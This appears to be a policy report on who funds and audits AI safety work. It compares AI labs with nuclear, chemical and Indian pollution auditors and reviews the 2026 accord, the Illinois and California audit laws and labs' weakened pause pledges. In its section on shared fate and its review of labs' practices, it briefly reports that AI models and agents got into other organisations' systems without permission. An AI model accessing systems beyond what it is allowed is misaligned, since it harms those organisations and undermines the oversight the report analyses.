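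The reviewers also found that company-funded studies scored no worse on most standard checks of quality. The bias probably comes from choices that even a careful reader of the published paper may not notice, such as comparing a new drug with a weak rival or not publishing a disappointing trial.

Several of these mechanisms exist in AI. A lab can choose which version of a model the evaluators see, and an evaluator who wants next year's contract has a reason to describe a flaw gently. Labs also control access to their models more tightly than drug companies can control access to a medicine once it is on sale.

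But the figure of 1.34 does not apply to AI research. Many AI safety grants fund work that does not test the funder's product. A proof in learning theory, for example, does not favour OpenAI or Anthropic in the way a successful trial favours a drug company. "Favourable" is also harder to define, since a finding that a model is dangerously good at hacking may embarrass a lab's safety team but impress its customers. Other researchers can also often repeat an evaluation of a public model within days, whereas a new drug trial may take years.

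The comparison is therefore strongest for company-funded evaluations of unreleased models, which nobody else can repeat. Once a model is released, researchers could check for bias by having groups with and without lab funding run the same tests on it. A consistent gap between their results would be the AI counterpart of the Cochrane result. Nobody appears to have published such a study.

### Do firewalls and mixed funding protect researchers?

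Defenders of company funding usually argue that rules can separate the funder from the findings, and that a researcher with several funders need not fear any one of them. Refusing the money would also mean fewer independent testers, and the labs would do more of the research themselves. Some funds' rules support this defence much better than others.

| Fund | Who pays | Who runs the selection | Main protection | Main weakness |
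|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Fund | Four labs and philanthropists | Frontier Model Forum | Some funders have no obvious stake in the labs | The Forum's member companies govern it |
| Alignment Project | Governments, companies, foundations and investors | AISI, with an expert panel | A public body runs it, and no company dominates the funding | Each funder may apply its own criteria |
| OpenAI Foundation | Its shares in OpenAI | Its own staff and board | Written terms with grantees | Its wealth depends on OpenAI's success |
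| Responsible AI UK | UK government | Academics | Public money | Ministers' priorities can change |

The Meridian Institute originally administered the AI Safety Fund independently of the companies. That separation depended on Meridian, which announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and it ended when the Forum took over the fund.

The fund's money is also less mixed than its list of backers suggests, because two of its philanthropic backers have ties to Anthropic. Jaan Tallinn led the company's first large investment round in 2021. Schmidt Sciences belongs to Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google who invested in the same round. The Packard and McGovern foundations have no such obvious connection.

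The Alignment Project's rules are stronger, though looser than they first appear. OpenAI says its contribution did not influence how the project chose grantees. The timing supports this for the first round, since OpenAI's money went to proposals that reviewers had already assessed. But each funder can score applications by its own criteria and set its own grant terms. Funders use that freedom. Amii (2026), a Canadian AI institute, reports that a Canadian programme paid for four Canadian researchers within the project. Choosing by nationality is harmless, but a lab could use the same freedom to avoid research that might embarrass it. The project could remove this doubt by publishing which funder paid for each grant. It should also publish its advisers' interests, since one of them, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board.

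SecureBio has described its firewall in more detail. The organisation detects pathogens and also assesses the biological risks of labs' models, including OpenAI's, before release. The foundation's grant can pay only for detection work, and a separate team with its own leaders and budget tests the models. The grant doesn't limit what SecureBio publishes. These are good terms, but they can't stop SecureBio from wanting another grant, and the plan this one supports covers only a year.

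Under Apollo's terms with OpenAI, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but may not request cuts because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how any cuts limit its conclusions. Apollo may use what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, which could exclude testimony that reveals a careless culture.

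No contract of this kind protects a researcher from a funder that stops paying. The AI Safety Fund had over $10 million at its launch in 2023. Its stated total was still over $10 million in December 2025, when the Forum was planning how to spend what remained. A lab that wanted to show it would tolerate criticism could commit several years of money in advance to a fund it could not direct or cancel.

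## What made outside bodies work in other industries, and do AI labs face the same conditions?

Researchers have studied the effects of outside bodies that checked on nuclear utilities, chemical companies and polluting factories in western India. The nuclear body probably made plants safer. The chemical industry's programme seems to have reduced accidents but not pollution. The Indian auditors were close to useless until economists changed who chose and paid them.

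### The nuclear operators' institute

On 28 March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted after a valve stuck open and the operators misread the situation. Eighteen months earlier, the same kind of valve had stuck open at Davis-Besse, a similar plant in Ohio, where the operators made much the same mistake but recovered in time. No clear warning reached Three Mile Island. President Carter's commission on the accident urged the industry to set and enforce its own standards. By the end of the year the utilities had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and every American company that ran a nuclear power plant joined.

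*Hostages of Each Other* (1994), by the political scientist Joseph Rees, describes how INPO works. Roughly every two years, INPO sends each plant a team that includes experienced staff from other utilities. The team stays about two weeks, watches people work, and reads their records. Managers must answer each finding, and the next team checks whether they kept their promises. INPO also gives the plant an overall rating from 1 (best) to 5.

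The public never sees these ratings, but the other utilities' chief executives do. INPO's president presented them at a yearly meeting, so the head of a badly run plant had to hear his result in front of the peers whose respect he most wanted. Poor ratings also cost money. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual insurer that the utilities set up after the accident, requires its members to belong to INPO and considers the ratings when setting premiums.

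These pressures sometimes failed. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, shut down the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that operators had slept on duty. INPO had criticised the plant for years, and its owner, Philadelphia Electric, had done little in response. After the shutdown INPO took its complaints to the company's board, and the chairman and the president both left in 1988. The case suggests that INPO's influence over a stubborn company depended on a regulator that could close a plant.

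The title of Rees's book refers to the industry's shared fate. After Three Mile Island, the NRC imposed expensive changes on every plant, including the well-run ones, and utilities believed that another serious accident could end the industry. The Price-Anderson Act also requires the owners of all the other reactors to contribute if an accident costs more than the plant's own insurance covers.

American reactors produced about 56 per cent of their maximum output in 1980 and about 88 per cent in 2000, and emergency shutdowns became much rarer. It is hard to say how much INPO contributed, because every utility joined and there are no non-members for comparison. The NRC also tightened its own rules on training, control rooms and emergency procedures in the same years.

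Profit accounts for some of the later gains. The economists Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram found that selling power in competitive markets and bringing plants under fewer owners raised reactors' operating efficiency by about 10 per cent. Catherine Hausman found that plants' safety did not get worse after such sales, and probably improved on some measures.

INPO's inspections also missed very serious damage that had built up over years at Davis-Besse, as did the NRC's. In 2002 workers there found that leaking acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin liner to hold back the pressure.

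Plant managers probably speak more freely because INPO's reports are confidential, and in 1992 a federal appeals court let the NRC refuse a campaign group's request for some of them. But this secrecy also means outsiders can't check whether INPO's ratings predict accidents, or whether a low rating leads to repairs.

### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Chemical companies feared new laws and public anger. Canada's trade association started a programme called Responsible Care the following year, and its American counterpart adopted it in 1988. Members had to commit to codes on preventing pollution, running plants safely, transporting chemicals and talking to their neighbours. The companies judged their own progress, and for more than a decade no outsider had to check it.

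*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), by Andrew King and Michael Lenox, compared members of the Responsible Care program with other American chemical companies, using the toxic emissions that plants have to report to the government. Companies that polluted more than expected for their plants' size and line of business were more likely to join. King and Lenox found no evidence that membership made companies improve faster, and some evidence that members improved more slowly than non-members.

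Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger reached a harsher conclusion in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013). They studied 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and tried to account for companies choosing whether to join. Members' plants emitted about 16 per cent more pollution, weighted by toxicity, than comparable plants outside the programme. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4 per cent a year, so the gap equalled roughly four years of progress.

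However, in a companion study of 2,963 plants, the same two economists found that Responsible Care made accidents less likely. Membership was associated with about three fewer accidents per 100 plants each year, a reduction of roughly 69 per cent. That implies about 4.3 accidents per 100 plants without the programme and 1.3 with it.

The most likely reason for the difference is who gets harmed. An explosion destroys the company's equipment, injures its staff and stops production, while legal emissions mostly harm people outside the company. A voluntary programme can help companies do what is already in their interest, such as preventing accidents, but may do little about harms to others. OpenAI's and Anthropic's repairs in 2025 were the kind of work already in a company's interest.

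In the early 2000s the American trade association began requiring members to hire independent auditors to certify their management systems. There is less research on the period since then. Hui Li, Neha Khanna and Martina Vidovic have compared members and non-members before and after the change, but their work has not established that certification made the programme a clear success. Certification could plausibly have had little effect, because certifiers check whether a company has procedures for managing safety and pollution, and a plant can have good procedures and still have high emissions. The companies also choose and pay their certifiers.

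### Auditors in Gujarat

The Indian state of Gujarat required its more polluting factories to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor measured the factory's pollution and reported to the state regulator, which could order the factory to close or have its water and electricity cut off. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported high pollution could expect to lose the client.

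Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested a different system with the regulator's help, and reported the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013). They studied 473 factories for two years. About half, chosen by lottery, joined the new system, and the rest carried on as before. The new system changed four things:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
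- A central pool paid the auditors a fixed fee, which was enough to cover the cost of an honest test.
- Other technicians measured a random sample of the same chimneys and pipes again, to check the auditors' figures.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their figures were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of factories broke the limit for particles in the air, but 59 per cent did. Out of 100 factories, 93 got a clean report, and even if all seven bad reports were correct, 52 of those 93 were over the limit. That is 56 per cent, close to the rate for all factories, so a clean report gave the regulator very little information.

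Auditors under the new system were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. The factories they audited cut pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread between factories, and the worst polluters made the largest cuts. A lottery decided which factories were in the new system, so differences between them can't easily explain the result.

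The experiment does not show which of the four changes mattered most. It did not test random assignment or central payment alone, so a scheme that copied only one of them might achieve less.

The same four economists also tested whether more frequent inspections would help. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018) describes a trial in which Gujarat's regulator visited a randomly chosen group of factories much more often. Average pollution hardly changed. The extra visits mostly found factories that were moderately over the limit, and these were unlikely to be penalized heavily because the regulator usually kept its heavy penalties for extreme polluters, whom it was already good at finding.

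### The conditions that recur

| | INPO | Responsible Care before certification | Gujarat's old system | Gujarat's new system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do outsiders inspect the work itself? | Yes | No | In theory | Yes |
| Does a bad result cost anything? | Reputation among peers, and higher premiums | Hardly anything | Rarely, since most reports were false | Yes |
| Is there a regulator in reserve? | NRC | Environmental and safety agencies, for their own rules | State regulator | State regulator |
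| Do the companies share a fate? | Strongly | Partly | No | No |
| Can a company choose its inspector? | No | There was no inspector | Yes | No |

INPO has an apparent conflict of interest because the companies it inspects fund it, but a utility can't choose its inspectors, negotiate a price with them or leave without putting its insurance at risk. Industry money seems to do the most damage when each company hires its own inspector and can threaten to end the contract. A shared levy that no company can avoid is much safer, even if the money comes from the same companies.

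The reform in Gujarat worked even though the factories there had no shared fate. Shared fate matters mainly to bodies without legal powers, because it gives members a reason to care about one another's mistakes.

In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), Jodi Short and Michael Toffel studied American factories that had promised the government to find and correct their own breaches of environmental law. Factories were more likely to keep the promise if regulators closely watched them and their competitors. They were less likely to keep it if they had made it under an explicit threat of punishment or had poor records. Regulatory oversight therefore helps self-regulation work, though perhaps least at the companies that most need to change.

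### Who chooses and pays for AI auditors?

The labs agreed to several kinds of outside checks in 2026, and American states passed laws on the subject. The main checks differ in what an outsider can see and what happens after a bad finding, but in all of them the lab chooses the outsider.

| Arrangement | Who chooses | Who pays | What the outsider may see | What follows a bad finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
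| White House accord | The company | Presumably the company | Left to the company | A report to a committee of its board |
| OpenAI's embedded evaluators | The lab | Presumably the lab | Work inside the company for a few months | The evaluator can report it, without confidential details |
| Illinois audits, from 2028 | The lab | The lab | All materials reasonably necessary, under the lab's security rules | A redacted report, and possibly a fine |
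| California's verification scheme, criteria due by 2028 | The lab, if it wants an assessment | Usually the lab | Whatever the lab agrees to | Nothing automatic |

### The White House accord

Trump and the heads or senior executives of six companies signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Each company committed to four layers of control: monitoring its models during training and deployment, an internal team to check that the monitoring works, an outside auditor or evaluator, and a committee of independent directors responsible for making sure that problems get fixed.

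The accord does not create a common government-appointed auditor or a single way of testing, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Companies will therefore choose their own auditors, and two auditors could examine similar systems in very different ways. The signatories promised to meet regularly to agree on standards, but they also agreed to hire auditors by the end of December 2026, which leaves little time to settle the standards first.

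The auditor's job is also narrow. Under the text in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), outsiders will assess whether the company's "controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended". If a lab intended to check one conversation in a thousand and does so, the auditor could accurately report that its monitoring is operating as intended without saying whether one in a thousand is enough. Responsible Care certification had the same weakness, since it dealt with a company's procedures more than its emissions.

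Under the accord, an auditor's bad finding goes to the board committee. Going to the board can work, as it did for INPO at Peach Bottom, but INPO was an outsider with a regulator behind it. The accord's auditor will be the company's own contractor. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes, so a committee that disagreed with him could do little more than try to persuade him. The four commitments also do not require anyone to publish the auditor's findings.

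The accord might still become legally binding. The signatories accepted that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", and companies that have already hired auditors may find a legal duty easier to accept. But Trump told reporters that the accord was morally binding and that AI companies should police themselves.

### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. In November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research and three other assessors.

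These evaluators should see more than almost any other outsider. Someone who spends four months at a company can learn how staff make decisions, including whether they treat a safety test as a formality. INPO's teams look for the same things when they watch control room staff at work. But the closest parallel is the NRC's resident inspectors, who have offices at the plants they oversee. The NRC employs them and limits how long each can stay at one plant, because people who work alongside a company's staff for years can start to think like them.

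OpenAI's evaluators have no employer of that kind. The lab chose them and decides how long they stay. Apollo's terms let it report unfavourable findings, but nobody can require OpenAI to act on them. The limits on using what employees say also handicap the evaluators, just as INPO's inspectors would learn much less if plant managers had a similar veto.

A short stay does have an advantage, because an evaluator who leaves after four months has less time to become part of the company. The labs could keep that advantage and remove the conflict of interest by letting someone else choose the next evaluator.

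### Illinois

In July 2026, Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois Senate Bill 315, the first American law to require large AI developers to have an independent audit every year. Lawmakers modelled it on earlier laws in California and New York. According to WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026), New York's version called for a single audit when a developer first became large enough to fall under the law. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), a law firm's analysis, describes the Illinois annual audit requirement as having no equivalent in either state.

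The law covers companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The text, in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, sets out how the audits will work from 1 January 2028:

- The lab hires the auditor and pays for the work, but the fee can't depend on the result, and neither may have a financial interest in the other.
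- The auditor gets all the materials reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of what the lab publishes. The lab may insist that the auditor reads them on its premises, and may restrict copying and note-taking.
- The report must say whether the lab substantially complied with the law, describe any significant departures and assess the lab's internal controls. It must also name the people who did the audit and any conflicts of interest they had.
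- Within 30 days of receiving the report, the lab must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state.

These are much better terms than the accord's. The auditor has a legal right to information, and the lab can't hide a bad report. But the ban on result-based fees protects less than it seems to. Gujarat's auditors had a reason to write clean reports even without a bonus, because they knew an honest one could lose them the next year's contract. An Illinois auditor will be in the same position, and the law doesn't require labs to change auditors periodically.

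Under the law, the state also receives a version of the report that the lab has redacted. The lab may redact material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, and must explain the general nature of the redactions. The attorney general and the state's emergency management agency can ask to see the audit report, but only with those redactions. By contrast, a regulator in Gujarat saw all of the auditor's figures, though most of them were wrong.

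If a lab breaks its own published safety framework, the Illinois attorney general can seek up to $1 million for the first violation and up to $3 million for each later one, which makes the framework enforceable. But $1 million is less than one day's revenue for a company that brings in $500 million a year, and $3 million is about 80 minutes' revenue for a company that brings in $20 billion. Under the EU's AI Act, the smaller company could face a fine of €15 million. Bad publicity from a critical audit will probably matter more to a lab than the Illinois fine.

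The penalty could also lead labs to set vague or easy thresholds, since a lab chooses its own and its lawyers will want to avoid fines for missing them. The law partly guards against this by requiring a lab that makes a significant change to its framework to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Researchers will be able to see whether frameworks become weaker in the months before the first audits.

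TechNet, a group representing technology executives, objected that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards or certification. The concern is reasonable because there is no agreed measure of whether a lab has adequately reduced the risk that its model helps somebody make a biological weapon. Gujarat's auditors had a number to check, and two honest auditors with good equipment would get roughly the same answer. Daniel Didech, who sponsored the bill in the state House, replied that small specialist firms and the large international accounting firms could do the audits, according to CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill*. His reply does not address whether different auditors would reach the same conclusion about a lab.

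OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill. They may expect to pass the audits easily, or they may want less careful rivals to face the same audits. In the two-lab game described earlier, a careful lab gains if a rule applies to its competitors, so a lab's support for a law is weak evidence that the law is ineffective.

Some parts of the law don't rely on the auditor. Labs must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours and send the state a summary of the risks from models they use internally, normally every three months. The law also protects staff who work on these risks if they report a danger, and labs must give them a way to report anonymously. A regulator who hears from employees as well as auditors is harder to mislead. Gujarat's regulator had a similar second source of information only once the researchers sent another team to repeat the measurements.

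### California

California approves auditors under Senate Bill 813 but lets labs choose whether to use them. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on 9 September 2026. In *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, called it the first framework of its kind in the country. An earlier statement from his office described it as voluntary.

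By 1 January 2028 the state's Government Operations Agency must write criteria for "independent verification organizations", auditors that have shown they can assess the risks of AI systems. According to the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), an approved organisation must be free from the control of the company it assesses, but may charge that company reasonable market rates as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. The agency must consult working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

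The law states that no developer has to hire one of these organisations. A lab that hires one gets no state endorsement, but a court may consider the audit if someone sues over harm allegedly caused by the lab's model. Labs therefore have some reason to keep a favourable assessment on file, but much less reason to commission a thorough one, because a report of serious problems could help the person suing.

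The law is stronger on penalties for bad auditors. The agency must set up procedures for suspending or removing auditors for reasons such as misrepresentation, conflicts of interest, poor records or weak cybersecurity. Auditors would then risk losing business by being too generous to a client, a risk Gujarat's auditors did not face until the experiment. But this depends on somebody discovering that a report was wrong, and the law doesn't require anyone to repeat a sample of the tests. The yearly report that auditors must send the state on their methods and funding will do little to show whether their findings were right.

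A second law, Assembly Bill 1405, deals with registering AI auditors and became law on the same day, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). The bill changed as it went through the legislature. The California State Assembly described a 2025 draft as applying to auditors who carry out audits required by state law. According to AGORA's *California AB 1405 (AI auditors)* (2026), a machine-generated summary, a March 2026 draft would have made auditors enrol with the state, banned conflicts of interest and set up a system for reporting misconduct. A lab's critics can use a register to find out who audited the lab and whether that auditor has a record of misconduct. But a register does not change who chooses or pays the auditor, or give the auditor any right of access.

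California's criteria are due on the same day that the Illinois audit duty begins, so labs may sign their first Illinois contracts before California has approved any auditors. If they keep the same firms, California's list of approved auditors will have little effect on the first few years of audits.

### Do the labs share a fate?

In 1979 most electric utilities had a monopoly in their own area, so a company in Ohio lost no customers by helping one in Pennsylvania run its reactor better. AI labs compete for the same customers, staff and investors, so they have a reason to hide safety techniques that also improve their products, and to welcome a rival's embarrassment. If a scandal at OpenAI sends its customers to Anthropic, it doesn't hurt both companies in the way that an accident at one reactor hurt all nuclear operators.

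There are also signs that one lab's mistakes affect the others. Before the accord, Anthropic had reported four cases in which its models got into other organisations' systems without permission, and OpenAI and Meta had disclosed incidents of their own. The accord's promise that models will not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways" covers all six signatories, including those that had reported no such incidents. A disaster could bring much stricter rules for every lab, as Three Mile Island did for nuclear plants. But the US government has also punished labs individually, for example when it blocked Anthropic's models and not its rivals'. The more often governments do that, the less one lab has to fear from another's mistakes.

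Governments could create a shared fate deliberately. A version of the Price-Anderson Act for AI would make every large lab pay part of the damage if one lab's model caused a catastrophe, which would give each lab a strong financial reason to find out what the others were doing. But a careless lab could pass most of the cost on to careful ones. If six labs split a $6 billion bill equally, the lab responsible would pay only $1 billion. The nuclear system reduces this problem by drawing first on the insurance of the plant that had the accident and by letting the insurer charge badly rated plants more. An AI scheme would need both protections, but nobody yet has ratings of labs that an insurer could rely on.

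Even then, the labs have no equivalent of the NRC in Washington. The standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning would include peers, as INPO does, but no federal agency could shut down a lab for ignoring them. The Illinois attorney general can only seek money. The European Commission, which has a new and untried power to order a model's withdrawal, is the closest thing to such a regulator.

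### Paying auditors from a common pool

The cheapest improvement would be to stop labs from choosing and paying their own auditors. Illinois already has most of what this requires, because its law charges each large developer a share of what the state spends running the scheme. The state could add the auditors' fees to that bill, assign an approved auditor to each lab and pay the auditor itself. The labs would still bear the cost, but auditors would not depend on the labs they examine for their next contract.

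Labs could fairly object that an auditor they didn't choose would see their most valuable secrets. The state could let a lab reject an auditor for a stated reason, such as work for a competitor, and publish how often each lab does this. Very few firms know how to examine a frontier lab, and some of them already work for the labs. If the state assigned auditors at random from only three or four firms, a firm would have a good chance of getting the same lab again, so the state would also need to limit how long a firm can audit one lab.

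The Gujarat system also needs somebody to check the auditors. With only six large labs, repeating one audit in five would mean about one repeat a year, which is too few to find a pattern. Rechecking a sample of findings within every audit would be better. A second team could rerun ten of the tests an auditor relied on, or check whether ten of the incidents in a lab's records ended as the auditor described. This would cost less than a second audit and give every auditor a reason to be careful.

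The Federation of American Scientists has proposed federally funded research centres as assessors. These centres could do some of the assessments because they already have secure buildings and technical staff. Government agencies would still make the final decision, as they do when they approve cloud computing services for federal use.

An assessor that takes no money from the labs can still come under government pressure. CAISI takes no fee from the labs it tests, but officials asked its staff to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026). A pool of auditors' fees would need protection from political leaders, such as a budget fixed several years ahead and a rule that audit reports go to the public and the government on the same day.

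## Have labs' practices changed, and did these institutions cause it?

Labs' practices have improved in some ways and worsened in others since 2023. More companies publish safety frameworks, and government testers see more models before release. But companies seem to tell the public less about how they build their models, and four leading labs have weakened promises to pause development. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic also stopped some of their training for weeks after their AI agents broke into other organisations' systems. Government institutes probably led labs to fix some problems in their models, and a promise to governments probably led several companies to write safety frameworks. Competition, accidents and new laws better explain most of the other changes.

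### Did companies keep their White House promises?

In 2023 the Biden administration obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple signed them in July 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to have their models tested, share information about risks, protect model weights and label AI-generated content. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions. A company earned a point for each "yes" supported by its own published documents. Two researchers scored all 480 answers separately and agreed on about 76 per cent, and the whole team discussed the rest.

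The average score was 53 per cent, or 16 points out of 30. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 points, and Apple lowest, with 4. One of Apple's points was for joining a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, a point every company earned. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17 per cent, with 11 of the 16 scoring zero. They also did badly on rewarding outsiders who report flaws, averaging 34 per cent. The average for labelling AI-generated content was 92 per cent, but half the companies got full marks because they make no audio or image models. The other half averaged 84 per cent.

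A zero means the researchers found no published evidence, so the company may still have kept its promise. For most commitments, companies had never agreed to publish evidence, and a lab has good reasons to keep its security arrangements secret. But labs could have disclosed something about their security, because at least one company had published an answer to each of the security questions.

The six members of the Frontier Model Forum had the six highest scores, averaging 74 per cent against 41 per cent for the other ten companies. The Forum has published reports meant partly to help its members keep promises like these. One question also gave points for belonging to a forum that shares information about risks, but this accounts for very little of the gap, which is equivalent to about ten questions. A bigger problem with crediting the Forum is that its members are among the largest AI developers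 and would probably have scored well without it.

Inflection AI signed the commitments in the same month as the six but did not join the Forum. Its low score of 11 out of 30 is weak evidence about the Forum's effect, because Microsoft hired most of Inflection's staff in March 2024.

The study also can't show whether the promises changed anything. Wang and colleagues scored each company once, on evidence up to the end of 2024, and had no earlier score from before the promises for comparison. They recommend that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment, partly to clarify which actions they would not have taken without it.

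Nobody appears to have repeated the scoring since, and some of it is out of date. In 2024 only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing private information with the government, for their agreements with the American institute. By 2026 Google was also providing models to government testers in Britain. Weight security is still hard to judge. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) leaves out companies' spending on it because they rarely disclose it. A Californian law passed in 2025 could have helped, but legislators removed a requirement to report code theft, according to the San Francisco Public Press' *California's new AI safety law created the illusion of whistleblower protections*.

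### Safety frameworks after Seoul

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. They also promised not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds they had set. Three labs already had frameworks, and twelve companies had them by December 2025.

Microsoft, Meta and Amazon all published their frameworks in the month of the deadline, which is good evidence that the promise mattered. Pressure from customers or the example of rivals would not explain why they published that month, and no law yet required a framework. The governments that organised the summits deserve more credit than the testing institutes, though the summits and the institutes came out of the same process.

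Mistral and the Chinese company Z.ai both signed at Seoul, but neither had published the promised framework by June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute. Their only penalty was a low grade in an index.

The published frameworks also leave the labs a lot of freedom. The institute's reviewers found that the frameworks rarely set numerical thresholds, so outsiders can't tell which test result would trigger stronger safeguards. OpenAI's leaders can override the company's Safety Advisory Group. Meta's framework gives its board no power over releases, and xAI's does not specify who decides. The Seoul commitments therefore changed many companies' written policies, but there is much less evidence that they changed what staff did.

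Laws have since made it harder to attribute new changes in labs' practices to the promise. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) compares the rules in several places. Since 1 January 2026, California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) has required large developers to publish a framework and follow it. The EU's Code of Practice asks for something similar. Companies can sign the Code to show that they comply with the AI Act, or show it another way. The Future of Life Institute noticed labs publishing fuller frameworks as the American and European deadlines approached.

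The voluntary documents may have had their largest effect by giving legislators a model to copy. The office of Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, said the bill would turn companies' existing voluntary commitments into law. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, found that state laws and the Seoul commitments both center on publishing a framework and taking steps to assess and reduce risks.

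### Scores for openness and safety

Two groups outside government and industry regularly grade the companies. Both reported lower grades in their latest editions, but neither drop reliably shows that the companies' conduct got worse.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 questions about what they disclose, from the sources of their training data to how many people use their products. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to just under 41 in 2025. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Companies disclosed least about their training data, their computing power and how people use their models.

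The questions became harder between the last two editions because the team added new ones and made the criteria stricter for several others, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's website. The team also scored four companies for the first time, including xAI and Midjourney, which lowered the average.

Amazon's score fell by 2 points, Anthropic's by 5 and Google's by 6, but OpenAI's fell by 14, Meta's by 29 and Mistral's by 37. Harder questions alone would probably have produced more even losses. Mistral's score may have fallen partly because it did not send the researchers a report, so they had to gather its information themselves, but that does not apply to Meta. Some companies also stopped publishing information they had published before. For example, AI21 Labs disclosed in 2024 how much energy it used for training, but did not in 2025.

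The 2024 edition provides rare evidence of an outside body changing companies' conduct. The researchers asked companies to submit reports and then worked with them for several months. Every company that had also taken part in 2023 published something new, and on average companies released new information on 16.6 questions. However, this was a university project, not the work of a government institute or an industry body, and the 2025 scores suggest that much of the improvement did not last.

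The index also contains some evidence about other causes. The three most open companies, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses, which can question a supplier before signing a contract. Companies that had signed the EU's Code of Practice scored slightly higher than those that had not. The five members of the Frontier Model Forum in the index all scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suspect that large companies want to avoid an embarrassing rank but have no reason to aim for the top. That would explain the members' middling scores without any influence from the Forum.

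The Future of Life Institute's index covers more than disclosure. In its 2026 edition, seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, including testing, whistleblowing and plans for controlling very advanced AI. They used evidence available by 3 June, a few weeks before the summer's worst accidents. Anthropic received the highest grade, a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Of the eight companies that also appeared in the previous edition, four received a lower grade and only Meta received a higher one.

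The new edition added indicators on harmful incidents and military use, and either could lower a company's grade even if its conduct stayed the same. Reviewers decide how much weight to give each indicator. They also have to take companies' official statements as true, which the institute admits is a serious limitation. Axios points out that several of the reviewers are prominent critics of the race to build advanced AI, and that the institute has campaigned on the subject for years. Mistral complained that the method penalises companies that publish their models' weights and leave customers to add their own safeguards.

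The index is more useful for its individual findings than its grades. None of the nine companies had run a trial on its flagship model to measure how much it would help people cause serious harm. Hardly any had let independent experts review the companies' safety tests. Only OpenAI disclosed how outside testing relates to its internal use of a model, and it indicated that testers had finished only after staff had been using the model widely for some time.

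### The labs that loosened their pledges to pause

Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, originally committed the company to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. According to Transformer, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers said the new version commits the company only to considering a pause.

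The new condition suggests that Anthropic withdrew its promise to stop alone because of competition. No tester had found a fault in a model, and no accident had forced the change. In the two-lab game described earlier, a careful lab facing a careless rival gets 2 but would get 3 by being careless too, and the promise committed Anthropic to accepting the 2.

The law might also have encouraged the change. SB 53 had taken effect eight weeks earlier, and a lab that has to follow its published framework has a reason to remove strict promises from it. But the maximum fine is $1 million, which is small for Anthropic. OpenAI had added a clause to its framework that takes competitors' behaviour into account in April 2025, before California passed the law. Google DeepMind and Meta weakened their pledges too, according to the institute. Competition explains all four cases better than the law.

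The change weakened one practice and may have strengthened others. The same framework commits Anthropic to outside reviews of its risk reports and checks on whether it follows its own procedures, and the reviewers still considered it the most detailed in the industry. But one reviewer argued that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". A promise with an exception for competitors gives every lab a reason to wait for the others. The exception is also hard to reconcile with the Seoul promise, which had none.

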